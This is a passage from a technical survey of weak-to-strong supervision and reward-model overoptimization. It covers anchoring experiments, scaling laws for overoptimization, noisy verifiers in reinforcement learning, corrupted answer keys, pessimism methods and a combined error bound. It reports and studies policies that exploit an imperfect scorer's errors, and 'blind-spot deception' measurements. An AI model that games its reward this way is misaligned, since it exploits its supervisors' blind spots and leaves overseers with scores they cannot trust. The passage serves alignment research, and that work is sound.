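Anchored students matched or beat their scorers in all 12 home tests. On unseen datasets, anchoring reduced the average shortfall from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The part of the shortfall caused by learning from weak labels instead of correct ones fell from about 1.2 points to 0.2.

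In its one clear failure, the anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 56.8% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, compared with 59.4% for its scorer. The same strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels reached only 58.4%, so better labels would not have closed the gap.

Anchoring moves the student closer to the fixed representation that the misfit theorem assumes. The results fit that theory loosely. Making the anchoring penalty 100 times stronger kept the representations closer to the original but lowered accuracy. Simpler restraints, such as early stopping, helped less overall in the setting where the researchers compared them. A penalty on weight changes gained more than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.0 points versus 7.9) but less on Anthropic Helpful (4.2 versus 8.2). Burns and colleagues had found no significant benefit from several similar restraints in preliminary tests.

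### Why an unseen dataset is a milder test than an optimizer

The responses in an unseen dataset differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to the reward model, so the model's errors affect the test only as often as the dataset happens to contain responses it misjudges. But optimizing against the reward model steers toward responses that it overrates.

Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one worthless response in 10,000 and ranks every other pair correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.98%. If such responses are ten times as common in another dataset, its accuracy there is at least 99.8%. But best-of-10,000 sampling from the original distribution returns a worthless response for most prompts, as best-of-1000 does in the first example of overoptimization.

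A change of dataset can still reduce average accuracy a great deal, as the drop to 54.4% shows.

The study includes one small test of selection, in which Llama reward models tried to pick the best of four candidate responses on UltraFeedback. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly 45.2% of the time with plain finetuning and 48.9% with anchoring, compared with 25% for random choice. The researchers did not report the weak scorer's result, so the test does not show whether the strong reward model selects better than the weak scorer. Choosing among four responses is also very light optimization, and the researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work.

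### Policies trained on fixed comparisons

In the tests above, the weak scorer labelled the same kind of data it was trained on. If a developer used it to label the outputs of an optimized policy, the data would be unfamiliar. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests a version of this problem with images. The weak model was trained on ordinary photographs and then labelled distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student was less accurate than the weak model.

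The proposed remedy, RAVEN, combines labels from several weak models and learns how much weight to give each as the student trains. The researchers also tested it on preferences, using weak models trained on helpfulness comparisons to label harmlessness comparisons. They trained the strong policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative on preference tasks, with GPT-4o judging the policies' responses.

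Tao and Li (2025) also used DPO in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. A model with 125 million parameters labelled the comparisons used to train policies with up to 13 billion. A separate reward model, which served as the standard of quality, gave the largest policy's responses an average score of 6.91 when the policy was trained on the weak model's labels and 6.69 when it was trained on human labels. The human labels are not a reliable upper bound, because the weak model's choice was of higher quality in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with the human annotators.

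These two studies evaluate text that the policy writes, so they come closer to the second stage than a test of reward-model accuracy does. But the training pairs are fixed, and the policy never gets a score for a new response during training. It therefore cannot search for responses that the weak model overrates.

### Confident mistakes where the weak model is unsure

Osooli and colleagues compared four ways of using a weak policy to train a strong one. They trained the weak policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, either by supervised finetuning (SFT) on preferred responses or by RLHF, and then used it to label new comparisons. They trained the strong policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either by SFT on the responses that the weak policy preferred or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, they trained a second reward model on the weak labels and used reinforcement learning to optimize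 the strong policy against it.

The test used 5,000 held-out human comparisons from each of two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. A policy's confidence in the better response is a sigmoid of the average log-probability per token it gives that response minus the average it gives the other. The weak policy's blind spot is the set of pairs where its confidence is between 0.25 and 0.75. Osooli and colleagues measured the share of the strong policy's mistakes that were in this blind spot and in which the strong policy's confidence in the better response was below 0.25. They call this share blind-spot deception, but acknowledge that it does not prove strategic intent.

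They also measured the variance of the strong policy's confidence across three rounds of relabelling by the weak policy.

| Weak training → strong training | PKU-SafeRLHF: variance | PKU-SafeRLHF: blind-spot share | HH-RLHF: variance | HH-RLHF: blind-spot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| SFT → RLAIF | 0.016 | 1.9% | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| RLHF → SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% | 0.025 | 4.0% |
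| RLHF → RLAIF | 0.088 | 45.7% | 0.050 | 7.3% |

Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between variance and the blind-spot share was 0.93, or 0.89 without the extreme case of 45.7%. Osooli and colleagues suggest variance could be an early warning, but did not test whether acting on it reduces these mistakes. On HH-RLHF, the setting with the highest variance did not have the highest share, so the weak policy's training also matters.

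In all four comparisons that hold the dataset and the weak policy's training fixed, the strong policy trained by reinforcement learning had a larger blind-spot share than the one trained by SFT. This may be a sign of damage from optimization, but the evidence is weak. The strong policies were wrong on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about as often as random guessing would be, so their confidence scores are a poor guide to which response people prefer.

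The study's risk bound averages over the weak policy's responses, so it does not cover the optimized policy. The experiments also lack an independent measure of true reward and use the weak policy's confidence in the response that people preferred instead. Even after reinforcement learning, the test measures only the probabilities that the strong policy gives to two existing responses, so a policy could do well on it and still write responses that exploit its reward model.

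## Experiments that optimize against an imperfect scorer

To test what optimization does, researchers need outputs that a model wrote or selected because they score well, and an independent measure of their quality. Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimization would cost too much, so most studies measure quality with a much larger reward model or a program that checks the answer.

### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

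In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled pairs of answers by always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold reward.

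Like the weak scorers of Burns and colleagues, the smaller reward models are small models trained on correct labels, so optimizing against them tests the direct route. The study does not test the two-stage route because it has no strong reward model trained on a weaker model's labels.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

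$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and $\beta$ sets how strongly optimization reduces it later. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

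The decline contradicts the simplest theory of scoring errors, which assumes that the true reward and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and predicts that the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

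Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. We therefore cannot tell from bounds stated in KL divergence which of two methods has optimized harder. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so the extra score was error. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

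### Reward-model size and policy size

Larger reward models allowed more optimization. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could be held constant across sizes while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. This fits the calculation in which a more accurate scorer delays the decline without preventing it. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

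Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to best-of-1000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that held in general, the fixed-label theorems would be more useful, because an improvement on the reference distribution would carry over to optimization. But all these reward models learned from correct labels. A strong model trained on weak labels could reach the same loss and still share the weak scorer's consistent mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit.

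The test of policy size bears most directly on weak-to-strong training. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times the scorer's size, against a reward model of 12 million parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the scorer's rating and the gold reward was almost the same for both. Tests with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster.

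This is weak evidence against the view that a wider gap in strength always makes a scorer easier to exploit. An online summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls it "very preliminary evidence", and it rests on two policy sizes. Both policies had learned from the same human demonstrations before optimization. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger policy may only have been better at imitating those demonstrations, in which case its outputs would show little of any extra ability. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer actively, and warned that the trends might break down for models that can.

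The same formulas can be used to estimate the gain from retraining the reward model. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, the predicted gold reward is higher by $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every step and that the fresh labels come from the gold model. Fresh labels from a weak scorer would repeat its mistakes.

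### How much optimization the training data can support

Later work reproduced the curve without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements of the outputs. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is unclear from these data. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that a weak policy is also a problem in this setting. A stronger model may generalize better from DPO's fixed pairs, as it does in fixed-label training.

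Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and moves at most $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most

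$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Each of the two terms in the minimum has its own short argument.

1. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the limit of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations for normally distributed rewards applies and gives the first term.
2. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so it can only expect an average reward from one. A limit like the one for best-of-n, $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, then gives the second term.

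Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a scorer that reach this order of gain. They recommend letting the KL budget grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data supports roughly 2.3 more nats. The theorem explains why gains can level off, but not why true reward can fall, because its constructed scorer is the best possible estimate given the data. Optimizing harder against such a scorer cannot lower the expected true reward. This reasoning does not apply to a weak scorer with systematic errors.

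They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as scorers. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, and they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each scorer. As the number of comparisons $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%, and the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest scorer, a straight-line fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a fit to $M$ itself.

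The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest scorer, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the square root. The square root did significantly better only for the two larger scorers trained on noiseless labels. The slow growth persisted in the noisy tests, where random errors changed a third of the 300,000 labels. All the scorers learned from the gold model's labels, and the study varied the size of the scorer but not of the policy.

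### Best-of-n on mathematics

The quality of a solution to a math problem can be measured by whether its final answer is correct. In informal tests, a model with 1.6 billion parameters wrote n solutions to a problem from the MATH dataset, and a classifier trained to recognize successful solutions picked the one it rated highest. As n grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell, as in the 1%-30%-69% example.

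Further tests added a stronger model that worked against the weak classifier. Instead of the solution with the highest weak score $w$, the procedure picked the one that maximized

$$(1-\epsilon)\,w(y) - \epsilon\, s(y),$$

where $s$ is the judgement of a stronger mathematics model and $\epsilon$ is a small weight. The selection thus leaned slightly towards solutions that the stronger model considered wrong. Even a tiny $\epsilon$ cut the share of correct answers by a large amount while the weak score hardly fell. When a weak scorer rates many solutions almost equally, a small preference decides which of them wins, and the weak score barely registers the change.

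The set-up is artificial because it assumes a selector that seeks out wrong answers, and because best-of-n does not reproduce the dynamics of training. But it isolates one way a model's strength could matter. The stronger model has more information than the scorer about which of two equally rated answers is right. The theorems about optimization have no variable for this information.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

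Many recent models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. These checks still make mistakes. An error is random here if the policy cannot influence which outputs receive it, and systematic if it affects a particular kind of output. Theory predicts that a policy can tolerate many random errors because they don't favor any kind of output. But a policy can raise its reward by producing more of the outputs that systematic errors favor.

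Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. At every step the model wrote 16 programs for a problem, and the update depended on how each program's reward compared with the group's average. With a chosen probability $p$, they reversed every test result for the whole group, deciding again each time a problem came up. They then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

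The reason such errors do limited damage is simple algebra. Reversing all the results turns each reward $r$ into $1 - r$, which exactly reverses every program's standing relative to the group. If $A$ is the correct vector of relative rewards, the model learns from $A$ with probability $1-p$ and from $-A$ with probability $p$. The average is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A,$$

which points in the right direction whenever $p$ is below one half.

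| Source of the training reward | Share of the signal left on average | Best true score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct test results | 100% | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups reversed | 80% | 0.894 |
| 20% reversed | 60% | 0.896 |
| 30% reversed | 40% | 0.880 |
| 40% reversed | 20% | 0.817 |
| 50% reversed | 0% | 0.599 |
| Judge model with 30 billion parameters | not applicable | 0.871 |
| Judge model with 4 billion parameters | not applicable | 0.704 |

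The untrained model scored 0.487. The trained model scored higher even at a 50% error rate, because the researchers never reversed a fixed penalty for answers without a code block. The table makes the result for low error rates look more precise than it is. In a comparison of late checkpoints, the loss at 20% was under one point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A single set of runs on graduate-level science questions also showed almost no loss at 30%.

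The structure of the errors mattered as well as their number. When the researchers reversed 10% of individual programs or individual test results instead of whole groups, the best score fell to about 0.86 and 0.85, respectively. Such errors can change part of the ranking within a group, whereas whole-group errors keep or reverse all of it. Each figure comes from only two runs.

In the last two rows of the table, another language model's predictions of whether each program would pass replaced the test results. The 4-billion-parameter judge is half the size of the policy, so this is a small test of the direct route with a weak scorer. The true score peaked early at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, while the judge's rating of the model's programs kept rising. This judge lowered the peak score as much as random reversals at a rate between 40% and 50%. The larger judge lowered the score by about three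 points.

The theory predicts this pattern for systematic errors, but the result comes from one run per judge, and the judge's ratings are for training problems while the true scores are for validation problems. Plesner and colleagues call it consistent with overoptimization but do not claim to have identified what the model exploited. They also stress that their random reversals do not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. Both judges approved more than 90% of the tests that programs really passed, but the smaller one wrongly approved more failures.

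Results on mathematics conflict. Plesner and colleagues cite Rulin Shao and colleagues, who found that Qwen models can learn even from incorrect rewards, and a 2026 reply by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, who report that noise harms training.

### Answer keys that stay wrong

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested more persistent errors in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For a fraction of the training questions, they replaced the correct answer in the key with the model's most common wrong answer, which then earned full reward while the correct answer earned none.

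With up to 30% of the answer keys wrong, most combinations of model and subject did about as well as with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more of the keys were wrong.

At 70% corruption, the reward marks correct answers as wrong on most questions, which violates the pseudolabel-correction theorem's condition that the scorer be right about most inputs in each class. Qwen's success does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition and was not designed for this setting. Qwen probably succeeds because the wrong answers have little in common, so no general habit earns the reward on all the corrupted questions, while sound reasoning earns it on the others. The reward repeats the same error whenever a question recurs, but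 its errors are close to random across questions. A weak scorer that consistently preferred one kind of faulty argument would be a harder test.

The difference between the model families resembles the misfit result. For Llama on mathematics, the training reward was nearly the same at every level of corruption, so the model learned the wrong answers almost as easily as the correct ones. In other settings, more corruption lowered the training reward because the models did not fully fit the wrong keys. In the fixed-label theorems, too, a student that can fit all the weak labels loses its advantage over the weak scorer. No theorem yet connects the two results, because in these experiments the model writes its own answers.

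Rahman and colleagues also removed the answer key and rewarded the models with signals that the models produced themselves.

- Self-certainty rewards a model for being confident in its answer. Performance collapsed in every setting.
- Majority vote rewards an answer that agrees with the model's most common answer to the question. It helped only the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

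In reward optimization, an output's score normally does not depend on the policy, but with these rewards it does. With majority vote, the policy can raise its score by making its answers more uniform without making them more accurate. The collapse therefore shows what happens when a policy can influence its own scorer, and is weak evidence about optimization against a fixed weak scorer.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to make a failing Llama model more tolerant of wrong answer keys. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter base model on an additional 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then finetuned it on worked reasoning with correct final answers. This model improved even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Finetuning on final solutions alone gave at most modest gains, and the version without additional pretraining did not meaningfully improve. They attribute the difference to faithfulness,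 meaning that a model's reasoning supports its answer.

The experiment supports the idea that a strong model's earlier training affects how well it learns from poor rewards. But the remedy depends on trusted supervision, since the finetuning data contained 43,500 problems with verified answers. A developer supervising a model on problems that nobody can solve would have to hope that finetuning on easier problems carries over.

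### Passing on a change in behaviour instead of a score

A weak model can also supervise a stronger one through the change that reinforcement learning made to the weak model's behaviour. Weak-to-strong preference optimization, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* describes it, uses the reward implied by a weak aligned model to steer a stronger model. Direct on-policy distillation, which rewards a stronger student with the log-ratio between the weak model after and before training, works in a similar way. In theory, it gives the student the policy

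$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_S(y)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student at the start, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_T$ are the weak model before and after reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the student's KL penalty. Suppose training made an output 10 times as likely in the weak model. Before rescaling, the student makes it 100 times as likely if $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 2.5 times as likely if $\alpha = 2.5$. These are the limits between which the method adjusts $\alpha$ by default.

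The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (reinforcement learning) | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (transfer) | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
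| R1-Distill-7B (transfer) | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (transfer) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The last two students were better than the trained weak model before the transfer, and they still improved. When the 7-billion-parameter student instead learned to imitate the trained weak model, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 56.7% to roughly 50%, close to the weak model's 51.3%. This agrees with the prediction that a student loses its advantage when it matches a weak teacher's distribution. The transfer also took little compute, about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. A full reinforcement learning run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 320 hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 160 hours for the weak model.

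The researchers suggest that the method avoids the overoptimization that comes with an explicit reward model, but their own measurements give less reason for confidence. When they varied the KL penalty, a higher transferred reward sometimes came with lower accuracy on the test problems. Training on responses of 6,000 tokens instead of 2,000 moved the student further in the weak model's direction, but accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 48.8% for the shorter responses. They suspect that the weak model's before-and-after comparison becomes unreliable late in long responses, where the text is unlike what the weak model normally writes. The implied reward is therefore also an imperfect score, with errors where a policy moves away from familiar text.

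The experiment also does not test weak supervision in the sense of unreliable labels, because the weak model learned from verifiable rewards and its signal originally came from correct answers. The results show that a small model can pass a useful signal to a larger one, but not what happens when the signal comes from a supervisor that makes systematic mistakes.

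## What a theory covering both would need

The fixed-label theorems bound the error of a strong reward model, and the optimization theorems assume an error of a given size. Combining one of each gives a guarantee for the two-stage route from the weak scorer's labels to the true reward of the optimized policy. This guarantee is an illustrative calculation, not a published theorem, and the ways it fails are informative.

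### A bound for both stages

Let $w$ be the weak scorer, $s$ the strong reward model trained on its labels, $r$ the true reward and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. As in the misfit theorem, $d$ is an average squared difference, here over the starting policy's outputs.

1. If the reward model's class of functions is convex and contains $r$, the theorem of Charikar and colleagues gives $d(s,r) \le d(w,r) - d(s,w)$.
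2. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so the average squared error on the selected outputs is at most $n\,d(s,r)$.
3. An average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error. With $\pi_n$ for the best-of-n policy, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[s] - \sqrt{n\,\big(d(w,r) - d(s,w)\big)}.$$

The square root is the allowance for error. In the two-input example, the weak scorer's error is 0.325 and the misfit is 0.245, a difference of 0.08. At n = 16 the allowance is $\sqrt{16 \times 0.08}$, about 1.13. An allowance this large guarantees nothing for rewards between 0 and 1, since it permits a true reward of 0 at any score. Yet if the two inputs are treated as candidate outputs, best-of-16 almost always picks the good one.

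The first stage does help, since optimizing against the weak scorer itself would need an allowance of 2.28. Because the allowance depends on n times the error, a student with a quarter of the scorer's error lets the developer draw four times as many samples for the same allowance. But an allowance of 0.1 at n = 16 would require an error of about 0.0006, less than a hundredth of the student's.

The full theorem of Charikar and colleagues is harder to use because it has extra terms that also go under the square root and grow with n. These terms account for the limited number of labels and for a truth that the student cannot represent exactly. The terms for limited labels shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels. Their contribution to the allowance therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the eighth root, so halving that contribution takes 256 times as many weak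 labels.

### Measuring the distance by chi-squared divergence

The same argument works for any policy $\pi$ that writes only outputs the starting policy can write. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)\big)\,d(s,r)}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality in their bound, with a correlation in place of the squared error. For best-of-n without ties, $1+\chi^2$ equals $n^2/(2n-1)$, roughly n/2, so the allowance in the example falls from 1.13 to 0.81. A sharper proof could not lower it much further, because if scores and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reward model with a squared error of 0.08 can overrate the outputs of best-of-16 by as much as 0.78 on average.

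A more accurate score makes the bound informative. In the 1%-30%-69% example, where the three groups of answers score 1, 0.8 and 0, the average squared error is 0.022.

| n | Average score | Allowance | Guaranteed share correct | Actual share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 42% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 52% | 88% |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 42% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.95 | none | 37% |

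The guarantee is far below the true value, but the two peak at nearly the same n. A developer with enough trusted labels to estimate the squared error could use the guarantee to decide when to stop.

### Errors on the policy's own outputs

Both versions of the bound start with an error on the starting policy's outputs and loosen as the optimized policy gets farther from the starting policy. A better theory would directly bound the error on the optimized policy's outputs.

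The misfit theorem can do this in one special case, because it holds for any fixed distribution. Suppose a developer has the weak scorer label the optimized policy's outputs, retrains the reward model on those labels, optimizes the policy again, and repeats this until neither model changes. The reward model $s$ is then the closest fit to the weak labels on the outputs of the final policy $\hat\pi$, so

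$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[(s-r)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[(w-r)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[(s-w)^2\big].$$

No factor for distance appears. However, the first term on the right is now the weak scorer's error on outputs that optimization favoured, and this error may be large. The loop may also never converge, since a reward model trained only on the latest outputs can give arbitrary scores to all others. Awano and Suzuki avoid this problem because their strong model generates its inputs from a fixed distribution.

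### Coverage and the amount of optimization

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on data that another policy collected, so it faces the same change of distribution. Its theorems usually assume coverage, meaning that the data include what a good policy would do. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to selecting outputs with an imperfect reward model.

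They compare the selected output with the outputs of a good policy $\pi^*$ and define coverage as $C = 1+\chi^2(\pi^*\Vert\pi_0)$. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's outputs are good, and $\pi^*$ writes only those in their original proportions, then $C = 1/p$. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's outputs. For rewards between 0 and 1, and for n above a multiple of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, best-of-n loses at most the order of

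$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second is the allowance from the two-stage bound. The best n balances the two and gives a loss of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general, since for every n there is a problem where the loss is at least of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

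Other procedures can do better than best-of-n, but only up to a limit. Huang and colleagues show that for any procedure and any coverage value $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a problem on which the loss is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For example, suppose two groups each make up 8% of the starting policy's outputs. The reward model scores every output 0, but the outputs in one of the groups are really worth 1. The squared error is 0.08 whichever group is the good one. A procedure that uses only scores and starting probabilities must give at least one group no more than half of the probability. If that group is the good one, the loss is at least 0.5, however much computation the procedure uses.

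### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues reach this limit, up to a constant factor, with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It aims for the policy that maximizes the score minus $\beta/2$ times the chi-squared divergence, which is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{s(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The method first draws n outputs to estimate $\lambda$. It then draws fresh outputs one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight in the formula, and returns the first one it accepts. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how hard the method optimizes, while n only has to be large enough for a good approximation. With a suitable $\beta$, the loss is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and further draws do not weaken the guarantee. In best-of-n, by contrast, n controls both the computation and the amount of optimization.

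Under a KL penalty, an output's probability grows exponentially with its score. Here it grows only linearly, so a small advantage in score cannot make a rare output dominate. In the 1%-30%-69% example, the two penalties give these shares of correct answers.

| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 77% |

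The same $\beta$ gives different amounts of optimization under the two penalties, so the rows are not matched comparisons. The table still shows that the chi-squared penalty works over a much wider range of settings, though it also fails eventually, and at $\beta = 0.002$ the policy writes only overrated answers. The difference between the penalties was much smaller in the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues.

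Huang and colleagues tested their method, inference-time pessimism, on tasks including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one open reward model as the scorer, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of inference-time pessimism did not fall with more draws.

### What pessimism costs when the scorer is weak

These guarantees are strongest for an accurate scorer, and the scorer here is weak. With a squared error of 0.08 and a starting policy that is right 30% of the time, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is 0.52 before any constant factor. Rare outputs need an even more accurate scorer. If one answer in 1,000 is excellent, limiting the loss to 0.1 against a policy that always writes such answers requires a squared error of about 0.00001. Pessimism keeps the policy close to what it already does often, so it may rule out the unusual answers in which a strong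 model surpasses its supervisor. Choosing the best $\beta$ also requires knowing the squared error and the coverage, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may know neither.

Another form of pessimism, used by Zhu and colleagues, subtracts a larger margin from a score when the data leave it more uncertain. If a weak scorer prefers a persuasive wrong answer in all of 1,000 comparisons, little uncertainty remains, so the margin is small.

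Using several weak scorers and distrusting outputs on which they disagree leaves the same gap. If two scorers rate an output 0.9 and 0.8, they differ by 0.1 whether its true value is 0.85 or 0.1. Li and Cai prove that, for fixed inputs, disagreement shows how the scorers' errors differ but not the error they share. Their two tasks look identical without trusted labels, and every way of weighting the two scorers has an expected excess squared error of at least 0.25 on one of them. A developer who knows the exact rule each scorer used to learn from the truth can recover part of the missing information. Developers could plausibly know this rule for small linear models, but not for human supervisors.

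### The tail of the errors

The same average squared error can come from errors spread evenly across outputs or concentrated in a few. The two-stage bound has to allow for concentrated errors, which is why its allowance grows like $\sqrt n$. If the errors instead had a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.08, no policy could raise the average error by more than $\sqrt{2 \times 0.08 \times \mathrm{KL}}$.

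| n | Allowance from squared error alone | Allowance with normally distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.97 |

A proof that training on weak labels makes large errors rarer could therefore be more useful than a proof that it lowers the average error. The misfit and expansion theorems bound only averages, so a student could satisfy both bounds and still keep the scorer's worst mistakes.

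Thin-tailed errors are not enough, because the result also depends on how the errors relate to the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* assumes the two are independent, which is doubtful for a weak scorer because it probably makes more mistakes on answers too advanced for it. A joint theory would have to describe this dependence in the weak scorer and show how training the student changes it. Training can make the dependence worse, as in the earlier example, where the more accurate student led to the worse choice.

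### A model of the student's strength

In the fixed-label theorems, a strong student has better representations. In reward optimization, strength also affects which outputs the policy can find, including those the scorer overrates.

Best-of-n on three models, scored as in the 1%-30%-69% example, illustrates this.

| Correct at the start | Overrated at the start | Best share correct | n at the peak |
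|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 88% | 10 |
| 60% | 1% | 94% | 5 |
| 60% | 4% | 84% | 3 |

The third model starts out twice as good as the first but ends up worse, because it writes overrated answers four times as often. The ratio of overrated to correct answers matters more than either number alone, and no theorem predicts how that ratio changes as a model becomes more capable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a rule.

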